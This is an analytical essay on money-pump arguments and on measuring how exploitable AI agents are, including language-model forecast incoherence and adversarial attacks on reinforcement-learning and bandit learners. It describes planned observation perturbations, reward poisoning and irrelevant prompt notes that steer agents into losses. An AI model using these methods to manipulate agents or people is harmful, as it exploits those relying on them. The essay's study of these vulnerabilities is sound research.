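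That rule requires more self-knowledge than it seems to. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, concludes that because a bookmaker needs to know an agent's probabilities to design a Dutch book, the agent must know them too, and he admits that this self-knowledge is not trivial. By the same reasoning, an agent facing perturbations would have to know how its own evaluation responds to wording, and few people could say how many cents a flattering adjective adds to what they would pay.

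Cyclic preferences lead to losses even when the agent knows everything. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed, it knows that it will receive up to three offers and that accepting any of them ends the trading. The first offer is to pay a small fee and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the third offer, so at the second offer it is really choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus the fee. It prefers A minus the fee, so it pays to keep something it already owned. (The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the corresponding argument against incomplete preferences.)

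Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. If a flip is a real change of preference, the two-good pump violates this assumption too. Someone who wants to hear jazz on Monday and opera on Tuesday might pay twice to exchange tickets without being irrational on either day.

Another objection is that the adversary may have too much power. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on Gustafsson's book, argues that how to interpret a series of trades is partly up to the agent. An exploiter who controls that interpretation wins trivially, because anyone who controls an important part of an agent's thinking can exploit that agent. Similarly, a drug that reversed people's preferences for an hour would make almost anyone pay for a swap and then pay to undo it, so we would learn nothing about any particular person from their losses.

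Comparing programs under the same perturbation budget partly answers this question. If the same rewording shifts one program's valuation by 50 cents and another's by nothing, their losses reflect a difference between the programs. But people also differ in how strongly a drug affects them, and we don't call the more sensitive ones irrational. Showing that sensitivity to wording is a fault requires a further argument.

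### Telling the agent about the change

One way to test whether the agent loses only because it lacks information is to remove the adversary's advantage. Suppose someone tells the agent exactly what changed and that the change makes no difference to the options. If the agent accepts this and still pays for swaps in both directions, ignorance no longer explains its loss.

In the two-good pump, the agent can avoid the loss by settling on one figure, v, for how much more B is worth than A. It will then pay less than v to get B and demand more than v to give B back, so the adversary cannot profit from the cycle. The agent can do this without knowing which description of a good is more accurate, and even if it still perceives a difference. Similarly, someone who has measured the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees them as unequal, but would not bet that one is longer.

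According to Rabinowicz, the philosopher Brian Skyrms attributed vulnerability to Dutch books to logical confusion. Skyrms considered an agent who accepts several bets one by one but would reject them as a package, because together they guarantee a loss. Such an agent evaluates the same arrangement differently depending on how it is presented. Rabinowicz disagrees with Skyrms's diagnosis, because a package need not be worth the sum of its parts. A knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives. This defence doesn't help an agent whose choice flips when someone rewords an offer, since the offer involves only one good.

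The clearest case against the agent is a reordered list. Order can be useful evidence, because many websites put their best options first, but it stops being evidence of quality once the agent knows that an adversary chose it. An agent that still pays extra for whichever of two lunches is listed first is making its own mistake. But reading a list of 300 hotels takes time, so a sensible shopper may stop after the first ten, whoever arranged them.

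If rewording an offer flips the agent's choice, the fault is usually in its preferences, provided the agent can compare the versions and see that they state the same facts. But wording can be evidence, as when a landlord calls a flat "cosy" to avoid calling it small. A system trained to predict text has general reasons to treat context as evidence. The agent therefore also needs to know why the wording changed, because words an adversary chose purely for their effect are not evidence about the flat.

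The test usually doesn't apply to imperceptibly altered images. People cannot see the alteration, but a program that values goods from photographs receives the exact brightness of every pixel. It doesn't know that the change is irrelevant, and if it accepts only pixels, nobody can tell it. We can apply the test to a larger system that contains the program. If that system has the original photograph, knows that the altered one shows the same good, and still pays according to the altered one's score, the fault is its own. If it has only been warned that some photographs are unreliable, the same payment doesn't show that the system is at fault.

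An agent that loses money because of a false label is normally only misinformed. A buyer who pays for a diamond and receives glass preferred diamonds to glass all along, and will stop paying after learning the truth. The buyer's preferences would count as faulty only if the buyer wanted a real diamond, knew that the stone was glass, and still paid more because of the label.

An agent that expects a distortion can still lose money, and it isn't obvious that its present beliefs are to blame. Rabinowicz gives an example, due to Christensen, that fits this situation well. Here it is in terms of rain at the weekend. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that by tomorrow its probability for rain will be 1/2 or lower. It suspects that such a figure would be too low, and that the right probability in that case would be 3/4. A bookmaker offers three bets that the agent considers fair when it makes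 them:

| Bet | Terms |
|---|---|
| Today | The agent pays $1 and receives $5 if tomorrow's probability is 1/2 or lower |
| Today | The agent pays $15 and receives $20 if it rains, with a refund if tomorrow's probability is above 1/2 |
| Tomorrow, only if the probability is 1/2 or lower | The agent receives $10 and pays $20 if it rains |

If tomorrow's probability is above 1/2, the agent loses its $1 and gets a refund on the second bet. If it is 1/2 or lower, the agent gains $4 on the first bet but loses $5 by buying a bet on rain for $15 and selling it back for $10, so it still loses $1 overall.

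The agent violates the principle of Reflection, under which, supposing that your later probability for an event will be at most 1/2, your present probability for it should also be at most 1/2. But Rabinowicz notes that obeying Reflection seems clearly unjustified when you have good reason to expect your judgement to get worse. The sure loss is therefore weak evidence that the agent's beliefs today are at fault. It would be stronger evidence of a fault in tomorrow's judgement if the agent then knew about the distortion, could correct for it, and still sold the bet for $10.

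### When the wording is part of the option

An agent could also say that it cares about the wording, and so made no mistake. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), which broadly agrees with him, explains how this works if each outcome is a complete history of the universe. Whatever the agent did, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those histories in which it did that.

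An agent might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it cares only about where it is, it has paid $150 for nothing. But it may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. AI Impacts, a research group, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer, who isn't worried because most people who buy a return ticket expect to end up at home with less money.

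To excuse the two-good pump, this defence has to assume that the agent cares about the path to an outcome as well as how the good it ends up with is described. After two swaps, the agent owns A under the adversary's latest description and has 98 cents less. If it had declined both offers, it would own A under the same description and still have the 98 cents, provided that the adversary would have changed the descriptions anyway. The two outcomes differ only in the money, so the agent must also have valued something along the way, perhaps briefly owning a well-described B.

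We can't simply forbid agents to care about paths. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world at a single moment would settle whether the writer had succeeded. Judging agents by such snapshots has another problem, which is that the same one never occurs twice. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older, with new memories and perhaps sunburn. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, but the second offer leads to a state in which they also remember refusing the first. No coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. The post concludes that coherence is a substantial claim only relative to the features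 that people consider important. (Its author later doubted the definitions used in the argument but stood by its broad thrust.)

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. A contribution to *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* suggests where a connection might lie, tracing the force of these arguments to a prior decision to describe a system as trying to achieve things in the world. That description is reasonable for a program that someone bought to save money on hotels, but it has to leave out most of the agent's history. A contribution to *a confusion about preference orderings* notes that money pumps work only if outcomes are described coarsely enough that past trades don't affect present preferences, and calls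 this a substantive assumption.

### Who may declare a difference irrelevant?

Gustafsson's rule treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so it can allow some preferences that appear inconsistent. He considers a person who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but who chooses mountaineering over staying at home because refusing to go would be cowardly. Gustafsson allows the person to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was the alternative.

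We can likewise ask an agent why it pays more for a warmly worded offer. If it says that it values courteous sellers, it should still prefer the offer after we reword it just as courteously. If its choice flips again, courtesy doesn't explain its behaviour.

The rule is harder to apply to tiny differences. If we are indifferent between two images that nobody can distinguish and treat them as the same, as seems right, we must also treat some very different images as the same, because a long chain of indistinguishable pairs can connect them. Gustafsson answers this problem for his lumps of sugar by allowing indirect comparisons. A cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps does not taste different from a cup with three, so we can distinguish one lump from two. The answer seems right, but it implies that an edit can be relevant even if nobody can perceive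 it.

An observer who applies the rule must judge what is worth caring about, and could easily be wrong about someone else's tastes. Gustafsson acknowledges that relying on such a judgment departs from a purely formal decision theory. If the agent decides what matters instead, it must do so before trading, because otherwise it could excuse any loss afterwards. Someone who declares that the order of a menu doesn't matter to them, and then pays more because of it, fails by their own standard. I think this criticism is the hardest to dismiss, but it is less convincing against a language model, whose declaration is also an output that might change if someone rephrased the question.

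When software trades on a user's behalf, the user has the best claim to decide what counts as a fault. The user pays for the swaps and probably doesn't care whether the program in some sense prefers well-worded offers. A flip that costs the user money is therefore a defect in how the program represents the user, even if its choices maximise some strange utility function.

The perturbation argument is therefore a criticism of an agent's rationality only when the agent knows about the change, accepts that it is irrelevant, could act on that knowledge, and pays anyway. The criticism would apply even to an agent that never met an adversary if, as Gustafsson assumes, rationality cannot depend on which situations an agent happens to face. In every other case, the argument identifies a vulnerability, and how much it matters depends on who the agent trades with, how often, and how much each trading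 partner can take.

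## How is the size of the exploitable loss measured?

The agent that paid 60 and 55 cents for $1 tickets on rain and on no rain was certain to lose 15 cents. If each ticket had paid $10 and cost ten times as much, the agent would have lost $1.50, though its probabilities would have been the same. A measure of incoherence therefore has to divide the sure loss by the size of the bets, and there is more than one way to define the size of a bet.

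In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane divided the loss by the money that one side or the other must set aside to cover the bets. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they compared six rules for choosing the divisor. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for a $1 ticket on its opposite, so that it loses 20 cents for certain. The size of each bet could be the most the agent can lose on it (60 cents), the most its opponent can lose (40 cents), or the payout ($1). The divisor is then either the sum of the two sizes or the larger one. Schervish and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.1 from the sum of the payouts and 0.2 from the larger payout. The other four rules give rates between 0.17 and 0.5 for the same prices, so two published figures are comparable only if they come from the same rule.

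Some rules for scaling a loss also give odd results in extreme cases. Someone who pays $1.01 for a $1 coin loses the most they could lose on that purchase, and so does someone who pays $5 for it. Dividing each loss by the buyer's largest possible loss therefore gives both a score of 1. Dividing by the $1 payout gives 0.01 and 4, which seems much more sensible.

### Arbitrage profit as a distance

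Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the loss by arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee against an agent's stated probabilities. The stake of a bet here means what the ticket pays if it wins, not what it costs. The stakes of the rain tickets add up to $2, so the arbitrage profit is $0.15 divided by $2, or 0.075 per unit staked.

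With many events, finding the best bets by hand is hopeless, but a computer can do it exactly. List every outcome that the events can tell apart. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, and let p_i be the stated probability of event i. The bettor chooses a stake b_i for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. Its profit in outcome j is

Σ b_i(M_ij − p_i),

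and it chooses the stakes that make its profit in the worst outcome as large as possible, while the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. This is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity to be maximised and all the limits on it are linear, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from coherent ones. It equals the smallest d for which there is a coherent set of probabilities where each differs from the corresponding stated probability by at most d. For the rain tickets, the nearest coherent prices are 52.5 and 47.5 cents, each 7.5 cents below what the agent pays.

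The first half of the proof shows that if some coherent probabilities q lie within d of the stated probabilities p, the bettor cannot guarantee a profit above d. If q gives the true chances, each bet earns b_i(q_i − p_i) on average, which is at most d times the size of its stake. The sizes add up to at most 1, so all the bets together earn at most d on average, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit. The second half shows that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d. Andrews and Sarkar prove this with the minimax theorem from game theory, which implies that a bettor who must commit to its bets before an opponent picks the chances can do as well as one who sees the chances first.

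One example concerns a stock's return on the next day. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range next to it, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the bettor collects a third and owes a third. Otherwise the bettor collects and owes nothing, and so keeps about 0.0111 in every case. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, so the correction matches the bettor's profit, as the duality requires.

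A coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. Their measure also depends on which questions the agent answers. Adding a question can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a score of zero on a short list of questions is only weak evidence that the agent is coherent.

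### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date. They showed a language model each stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. Four ranges of possible returns combine to form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

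The 15 models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. By the duality, making a model's 14 answers coherent would mean moving at least one of them by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral. Rounding explains almost none of this, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

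Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The training data for some of the other models may have included the outcomes, which could distort their accuracy scores but does not invalidate the measure of coherence.

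The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that linked two stocks or several days made it more incoherent, even when the number of questions stayed the same. In the test most relevant to perturbations, Andrews and Sarkar added seven short notes to the question, supposedly from the person asking. One was about having had coffee that morning, and another was about a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes raised the arbitrage profit significantly. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but offered a gut feeling of around 70%.

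Even if a user's optimism is weak evidence about a stock, it should not make the model's answers incoherent. If a note made the model think a rise more likely and a fall correspondingly less likely, nobody could profit from the new answers. The notes must have shifted related answers by amounts that did not fit together. Suppose that mentioning 70% moved a model's answers for an event and its opposite from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.40 and 0.70. The answers would then add up to 1.10, and the arbitrage profit would be 0.05.

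Andrews and Sarkar report that adding notes with irrelevant details can increase one model's incoherence score tenfold. That model had the lowest starting score of the 15, at 0.0021, so a tenfold increase still brings it to only about a tenth of Mistral's score without any note. Nobody has shown that the notes would have a similar effect on the other 14 models.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence probably comes from answering each question without the others in its prompt; randomness is not the main cause. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question five times, 95% of its answers were the same all five times, and averaging the five reduced the incoherence only modestly. Asking all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all of it.

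No money changed hands in any of this work. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on the model's forecasts, and that the "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial returns. A real bettor would need the model, or someone relying on it, to accept bets at the stated odds, in both directions and for the chosen amounts. The measure doesn't require known outcomes, so the researchers could apply it to forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes a similar test as a training objective.

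### When the price moves against the bettor

A bettor who trades at fixed prices earns the same on every ticket. In many markets, buying pushes the price up. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure profit against a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its price after every trade. If a bettor moves the price of an event from p to p′ and the event then happens, the bettor earns log p′ − log p. Suppose a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite. The largest profit a bettor can guarantee is then

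−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives quite different results from profit per unit staked at fixed prices:

| Probabilities for an event and its opposite | Profit per unit staked at fixed prices | Profit against the logarithmic market maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The last two pairs are equally far from summing to 1, so they have the same arbitrage profit at fixed prices. Paleka and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, and I agree that it often is, since a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance. Their metric treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. It also shrinks much faster as errors get smaller. From the second row to the first, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the profit by a factor of about 100, because the price moves against the bettor before they can earn much.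 The middle column better describes a program that keeps quoting the same price however often people trade with it.

Paleka and colleagues apply the metric to ten logical rules. One is that a question and its paraphrase should receive the same probability. This is a case of the law of one price, which requires a proposition or good to have the same price however it is presented. They count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, about what a bettor could earn from the second row. The profits from all the rules are in the same units, so they can be added. They found that more consistent models had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules, though other rules gave little signal.

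### Measures for choices

Most agents don't state probabilities, and an observer sees only what they bought and at what prices. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use such records to calculate a money pump index, the share of a consumer's spending that an arbitrageur could extract.

A small example from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, shows how this works. Here it is with groceries:

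| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | The shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each week, the shopper buys more of whatever is more expensive and passes over a cheaper basket that they buy in the other week. If the shopper prefers more food to less, no stable ranking of the baskets explains these choices. An arbitrageur who starts with the first basket could sell it to the shopper for $5 in week 1 and buy the second for $4. In week 2, the arbitrageur could sell the second basket to the shopper for $5 and buy the first back for $4, ending up with the original basket and $2 more. The shopper spent $10 in total, so the index is $2/$10, or 20%.

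An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on how much wasted spending one must tolerate before the contradiction disappears. In this example it is 0.8, which again means 20%, but it can differ greatly from the money pump index. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct three purchases that are essentially coherent by Afriat's index, even though an arbitrageur could extract almost all of the spending. This happens because Afriat's index breaks a cycle at its weakest link and ignores the other links, while the money pump index adds up the profit on all of them.

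"The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations" applies its index to the supermarket purchases of 494 American households over two years. Of these, 396 made choices that no single utility function could explain. The typical index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month, and errors in the recorded prices could account for a loss of that size. The paper calls the arbitrageur in the calculation "a fictional character" and takes no position on whether real arbitrageurs would drive such consumers out of the market.

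Each household contributed 26 purchases, which can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) averaged over only the cycles of two to four purchases. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the average or median over all cycles is impractical for large datasets. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average by sampling. His method puts the purchases in a random order, takes a fixed set of cycles from that order (625 for 26 purchases), and repeats this with new orders. Short cycles appear in more of the orders than long ones, so he weights each cycle to correct for this. On the same supermarket data, the method gives an average of 6.07%, against 6.10% from the short cycles alone, so leaving out the longer cycles barely changed the result there.

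Lanier and colleagues assume that a shopper values goods in money and subtracts the price. They prove that the most an arbitrageur could extract over the whole record equals the least value the shopper can have wasted, whatever the goods are worth to the shopper. This result for choices resembles the duality for probabilities. Suppose the second basket is worth d dollars more to the shopper than the first. Buying the first basket in week 1 wasted at least d + 1 dollars, and buying the second in week 2 wasted at least 1 − d. The total is at least $2 for any d, because the unknown difference in value cancels, as it did in the two-good pump.

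### How large an error would excuse the choices?

We can also treat the agent as coherent but misperceiving something, and calculate how large the misperception must have been. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) does this for expected utility with risk aversion, which is a stricter standard than having some utility function.

Suppose we replace the apples and loaves in the table with points that pay out if a fair coin lands heads and points that pay out if it lands tails. Buying more points of the expensive kind makes no sense, because both kinds are equally likely to pay out. The choices would make sense if the person had perceived the two prices as equal, an error of a factor of 2, or had believed that the side with the more expensive points was twice as likely to come up. Echenique, Imai and Saito write the necessary factor as 1 + e, so here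 e is 1. They prove that the smallest e is the same whether one attributes the error to prices, beliefs or utilities.

They calculated e for 3,719 people in three earlier experiments, each of whom had made 25 choices of this kind. Only five others had been exactly coherent. The median e was between 2.1 and 2.7, depending on the experiment, so a typical person must have misjudged a relative price by a factor of more than 3 at least once. Because e reflects each person's worst choice, a single slip of the mouse could produce a high score, but recalculating it without the one or two worst choices did not change the main patterns. Many people with a high e had made choices that some utility function could explain perfectly, so an arbitrageur looking for the cycles in the money pump index would have found none.

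This e is the smallest hypothetical change that would make an incoherent pattern of choice coherent. Despite the resemblance, it is not a perturbation budget, which limits the real changes that could make a coherent pattern incoherent.

### What a single number hides

A flip rate is the simplest summary of an unstable agent, but probably the most misleading, because it leaves out how much the agent loses on each flip. If a perturbation makes an agent take the worse of two options at the same price, the agent loses the difference between what the two options are worth by its unperturbed values. A booking program that flips on 30 of 100 choices and loses 1 cent each time loses 30 cents in total, while one that flips on only 2 of 100 but loses $50 each time loses $100.

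Average losses are a better measure, but they don't show how the loss is distributed. Suppose one program loses 1 cent on each of 100 bookings, and another loses $1 on one of its 100 bookings and nothing on the rest. Their average losses are equal, but an adversary who can repeat any one booking 100 times takes $1 from the first program and $100 from the second. Small losses also add up with repetition. At GPT-OSS-120B's average loss of 0.0021 per unit staked, a bettor would need to stake almost $500 to make $1, which is a lot for one bet but very little for software that trades all day.

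The measures also differ in what they allow the opponent to do:

| Measure | Who chooses the inputs? | What does the opponent choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of incoherence | Nobody in particular; the prices are given | Which bets to make, and how large |
| Arbitrage profit | The researcher, who fixes the questions and their wording in advance | Which bets to make, and how large, after seeing every answer |
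| Profit against a logarithmic market maker | The researcher, who writes sets of logically related questions | How far to move each price |
| Money pump index | The shops, which set the prices | Which basket to buy and sell, and when |
| Smallest e | The experimenter, who sets the prices | Nothing; there is no opponent |

None of these opponents can change how a question or an offer looks. In the experiment with irrelevant notes, the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the measured profits exclude what a bettor could gain by choosing a different note for each question. That extra profit can exist even if the agent scores zero every time. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.50 and no rain 0.50, but says 0.58 and 0.42 after a note about coffee. Each pair is coherent, so the arbitrage profit is zero with or without the note. But a bettor who controls the note can buy the rain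 ticket for 50 cents without the note and the no-rain ticket for 42 cents with it. The bettor pays 92 cents for a guaranteed dollar, which is a profit of 8 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 0.04 per unit staked.

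## How can an adversary plan a whole sequence of small perturbations?

When a bettor attaches one note to a question about rain and a different note to the question about no rain, neither perturbation affects the profit from the other. But in many tasks, an early choice changes which choices come later. For example, the choice of flight determines which hotels are within reach. An adversary may then do best by accepting a smaller profit now for a larger one later.

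Suppose a program books a trip in three steps, choosing a flight, then a hotel, then a ride to the hotel. An adversary can shift the perceived difference between any two options by at most $10. If the program makes the best choices afterwards, flight A is the best, flight B is worth $8 less than A, and flight C $2 less than A. A and B land in the city centre, where one hotel and one ride are each $30 better than any other, so the adversary cannot flip those choices. C lands in an outlying town, where the two hotels differ by $9 and so do the two rides.

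| Adversary | Loss on the flight | Loss on the hotel | Loss on the ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the most harm at each step | $8 (flight B) | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| Plans ahead | $2 (flight C) | $9 | $9 | $20 |

The planner works backwards from the last choice. In the outlying town, that choice is worth $9 to the adversary, so getting the program there before it picks a hotel is worth $18. Flight C therefore earns the adversary $2 + $18 = $20, compared with $8 for flight B.

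The same reasoning works for a task of any length. Let W(s) be the most that the adversary can still take from an agent in situation s. Then

W(s) = max [loss now + W(s′)],

where the maximum is over the permitted perturbations and s′ is the situation that follows from the agent's response. If chance also affects what follows, the adversary averages over the possibilities. This makes the attack a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the next situation. The adversary's actions are the perturbations, and its reward is the agent's loss. If the adversary wants to bring the agent to a particular situation, its reward is arrival there.

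The booking program ends up with a trip worth $20 less than the best one, judged by its unperturbed values. This is a weaker result than the sure loss in the two-good pump, because the flattering description of flight C might have been accurate. The same doubt applies to experiments on planned attacks, since an agent can end up where the adversary wanted without having followed a dominated sequence.

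### Programs that play games and control robots

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked such programs in five Atari games. They changed each pixel in the screen images that the programs received by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing the games themselves.

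An earlier attack had altered every image, but Lin and colleagues altered an image only when the program strongly preferred one action to another. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way matters only when the ball is close. Altering about 25% of the images reduced the programs' scores as much as altering all of them. The attack therefore worked when the program's preference was strongest, even though each pixel could change only slightly. The timing rule is a shortcut, not a full plan, because a 100-step game has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of moments to attack, far too many to compare.

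Their other attack does plan ahead, to bring the program to a chosen state of the game. The adversary samples 2,000 series of actions and uses a separate network to predict the screen each would lead to. It keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples new series resembling those, and repeats the process a few times. It then alters the current image so that the program takes the first action of the best series. Once the game has moved on, the adversary plans again from the new state, which lets it recover when the program does something unexpected.

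In three of the five games, this attack brought the program to the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It worked less well in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and make the screen harder to predict. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by taking random actions, so a target was not necessarily bad for the program. The attack could therefore steer the program, but the experiment did not show that it led the program into a dominated sequence of choices. The timed attack did lower the programs' scores, but only on average, in games that partly depend on chance.

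*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal model. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent a state from a permitted set B(s), the perturbation budget. The agent chooses its action based on the state it sees, but the action takes effect in s. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the agent, like the one in the two-good pump, follows a fixed rule that depends only on its current observation, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Any method that can train an agent can therefore also train an adversary against it.

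They also proved a limit on the damage. The agent's loss is at most a constant α times the largest shift that a permitted perturbation can cause in its probabilities of choosing each action. The constant is

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest possible reward in one step),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, α is 182. The agent's total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so it can never lose more than 20, and the limit is informative only when the probabilities shift by less than about 11 percentage points. This helps an agent that randomises smoothly among its options. For one that always takes its top-ranked option, a flip changes a probability from 0 to 1, so a single state in which the adversary can flip its choice is enough to make the guarantee useless.

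One of their examples has three states. The best policy for ordinary conditions earns nothing if the adversary always shows the agent the wrong state. An agent that acts at random earns less in ordinary conditions, but the adversary can't reduce its reward because the agent ignores what it sees.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest example of a dominated sequence in this research. An agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal, which ends the game, and losing 1 point whenever it enters a trap. Without interference, it goes straight to the goal. The adversary can make the agent believe it is one square away from its true position. By planning these small errors, the adversary sends the agent into a trap again and again, so its losses grow without limit, even though another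 series of moves was certain to reach the goal. The agent used an exact table of values instead of a neural network, so the weakness did not come from quirks of image recognition.

An agent that acts on a false position has been misinformed, so its preferences need not be at fault. But it could have inferred more about its true position from its earlier observations and moves. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy that uses this history and withstands the same adversary.

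They also trained adversaries against simulated robots that earn reward by moving forwards. An earlier strong attack made the robots stop, leaving them with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The trained adversary made them move backwards and earn a large negative reward. Like the adversaries that researchers trained to beat strong Go programs, it learned by practising against its target many times and needed no access to the target's inner workings.

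### Corrupting what an agent learns

The agents above had finished learning. An adversary can also attack an agent that is still learning which option is best, and make it settle on a bad one.

The usual model is a bandit task, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a reward that varies at random around that arm's average. It doesn't know the averages, so it has to try each arm enough to estimate them without wasting too many pulls on poor arms. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements.

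In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the adversary sees the true reward after each pull and can change it before it reaches the learner. The adversary tries to make the learner pull a particular inferior arm almost every time while keeping the total size of its changes small.

Jun and colleagues had the adversary lower the reported rewards of the better arms until those arms looked worse than the inferior target arm. The learner then mostly avoids the better arms, so the adversary has to alter rewards only on the rare rounds when the learner tries one again. Raising the target arm's reported reward instead would require changes on almost every round.

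Those occasions become rarer over time. Suppose a learner usually pulls the arm with the best average so far, but in round t picks an arm at random with probability 1/t. It makes about 10 random picks in the first 10,000 rounds and only about 2 more in the next 90,000. The total size of the adversary's changes grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million roughly doubles it.

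In one simulation, this learner chose between two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1. It pulled the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack, and 9,994 times with it. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, a popular algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often. Over 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

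*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) examines whether UCB can be attacked with less total perturbation. It presents a new attack and the first proof of a minimum perturbation that any attack needs. The new attack's total exceeds this minimum only by a factor that grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

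The adversary's changes to the rewards are small in total, but individual changes can be large. Jun and colleagues put no upper limit on how far the adversary may lower a single reward, and the attack on UCB starts with a large change. The changes also misreport the rewards the learner earned, so the learner's fault, if any, is trusting its reward signal. Any one pull of the worse arm might have earned more than the better arm would have, so the learner's sequence of pulls is not strictly dominated, although after thousands of pulls the learner is almost certain to be behind.

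### Steering people

An adversary can practise against a program millions of times, but not against a person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore built a model of human choices for the adversary to practise against. They recorded people doing a task without an adversary, and fitted a recurrent neural network to predict each next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network, and tested it on new people recruited online.

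The networks fitted to human choices were very small. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists 10 units for the first task below, 8 for the second and 3 for the third.

| Task | What the adversary could vary | People used to fit the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
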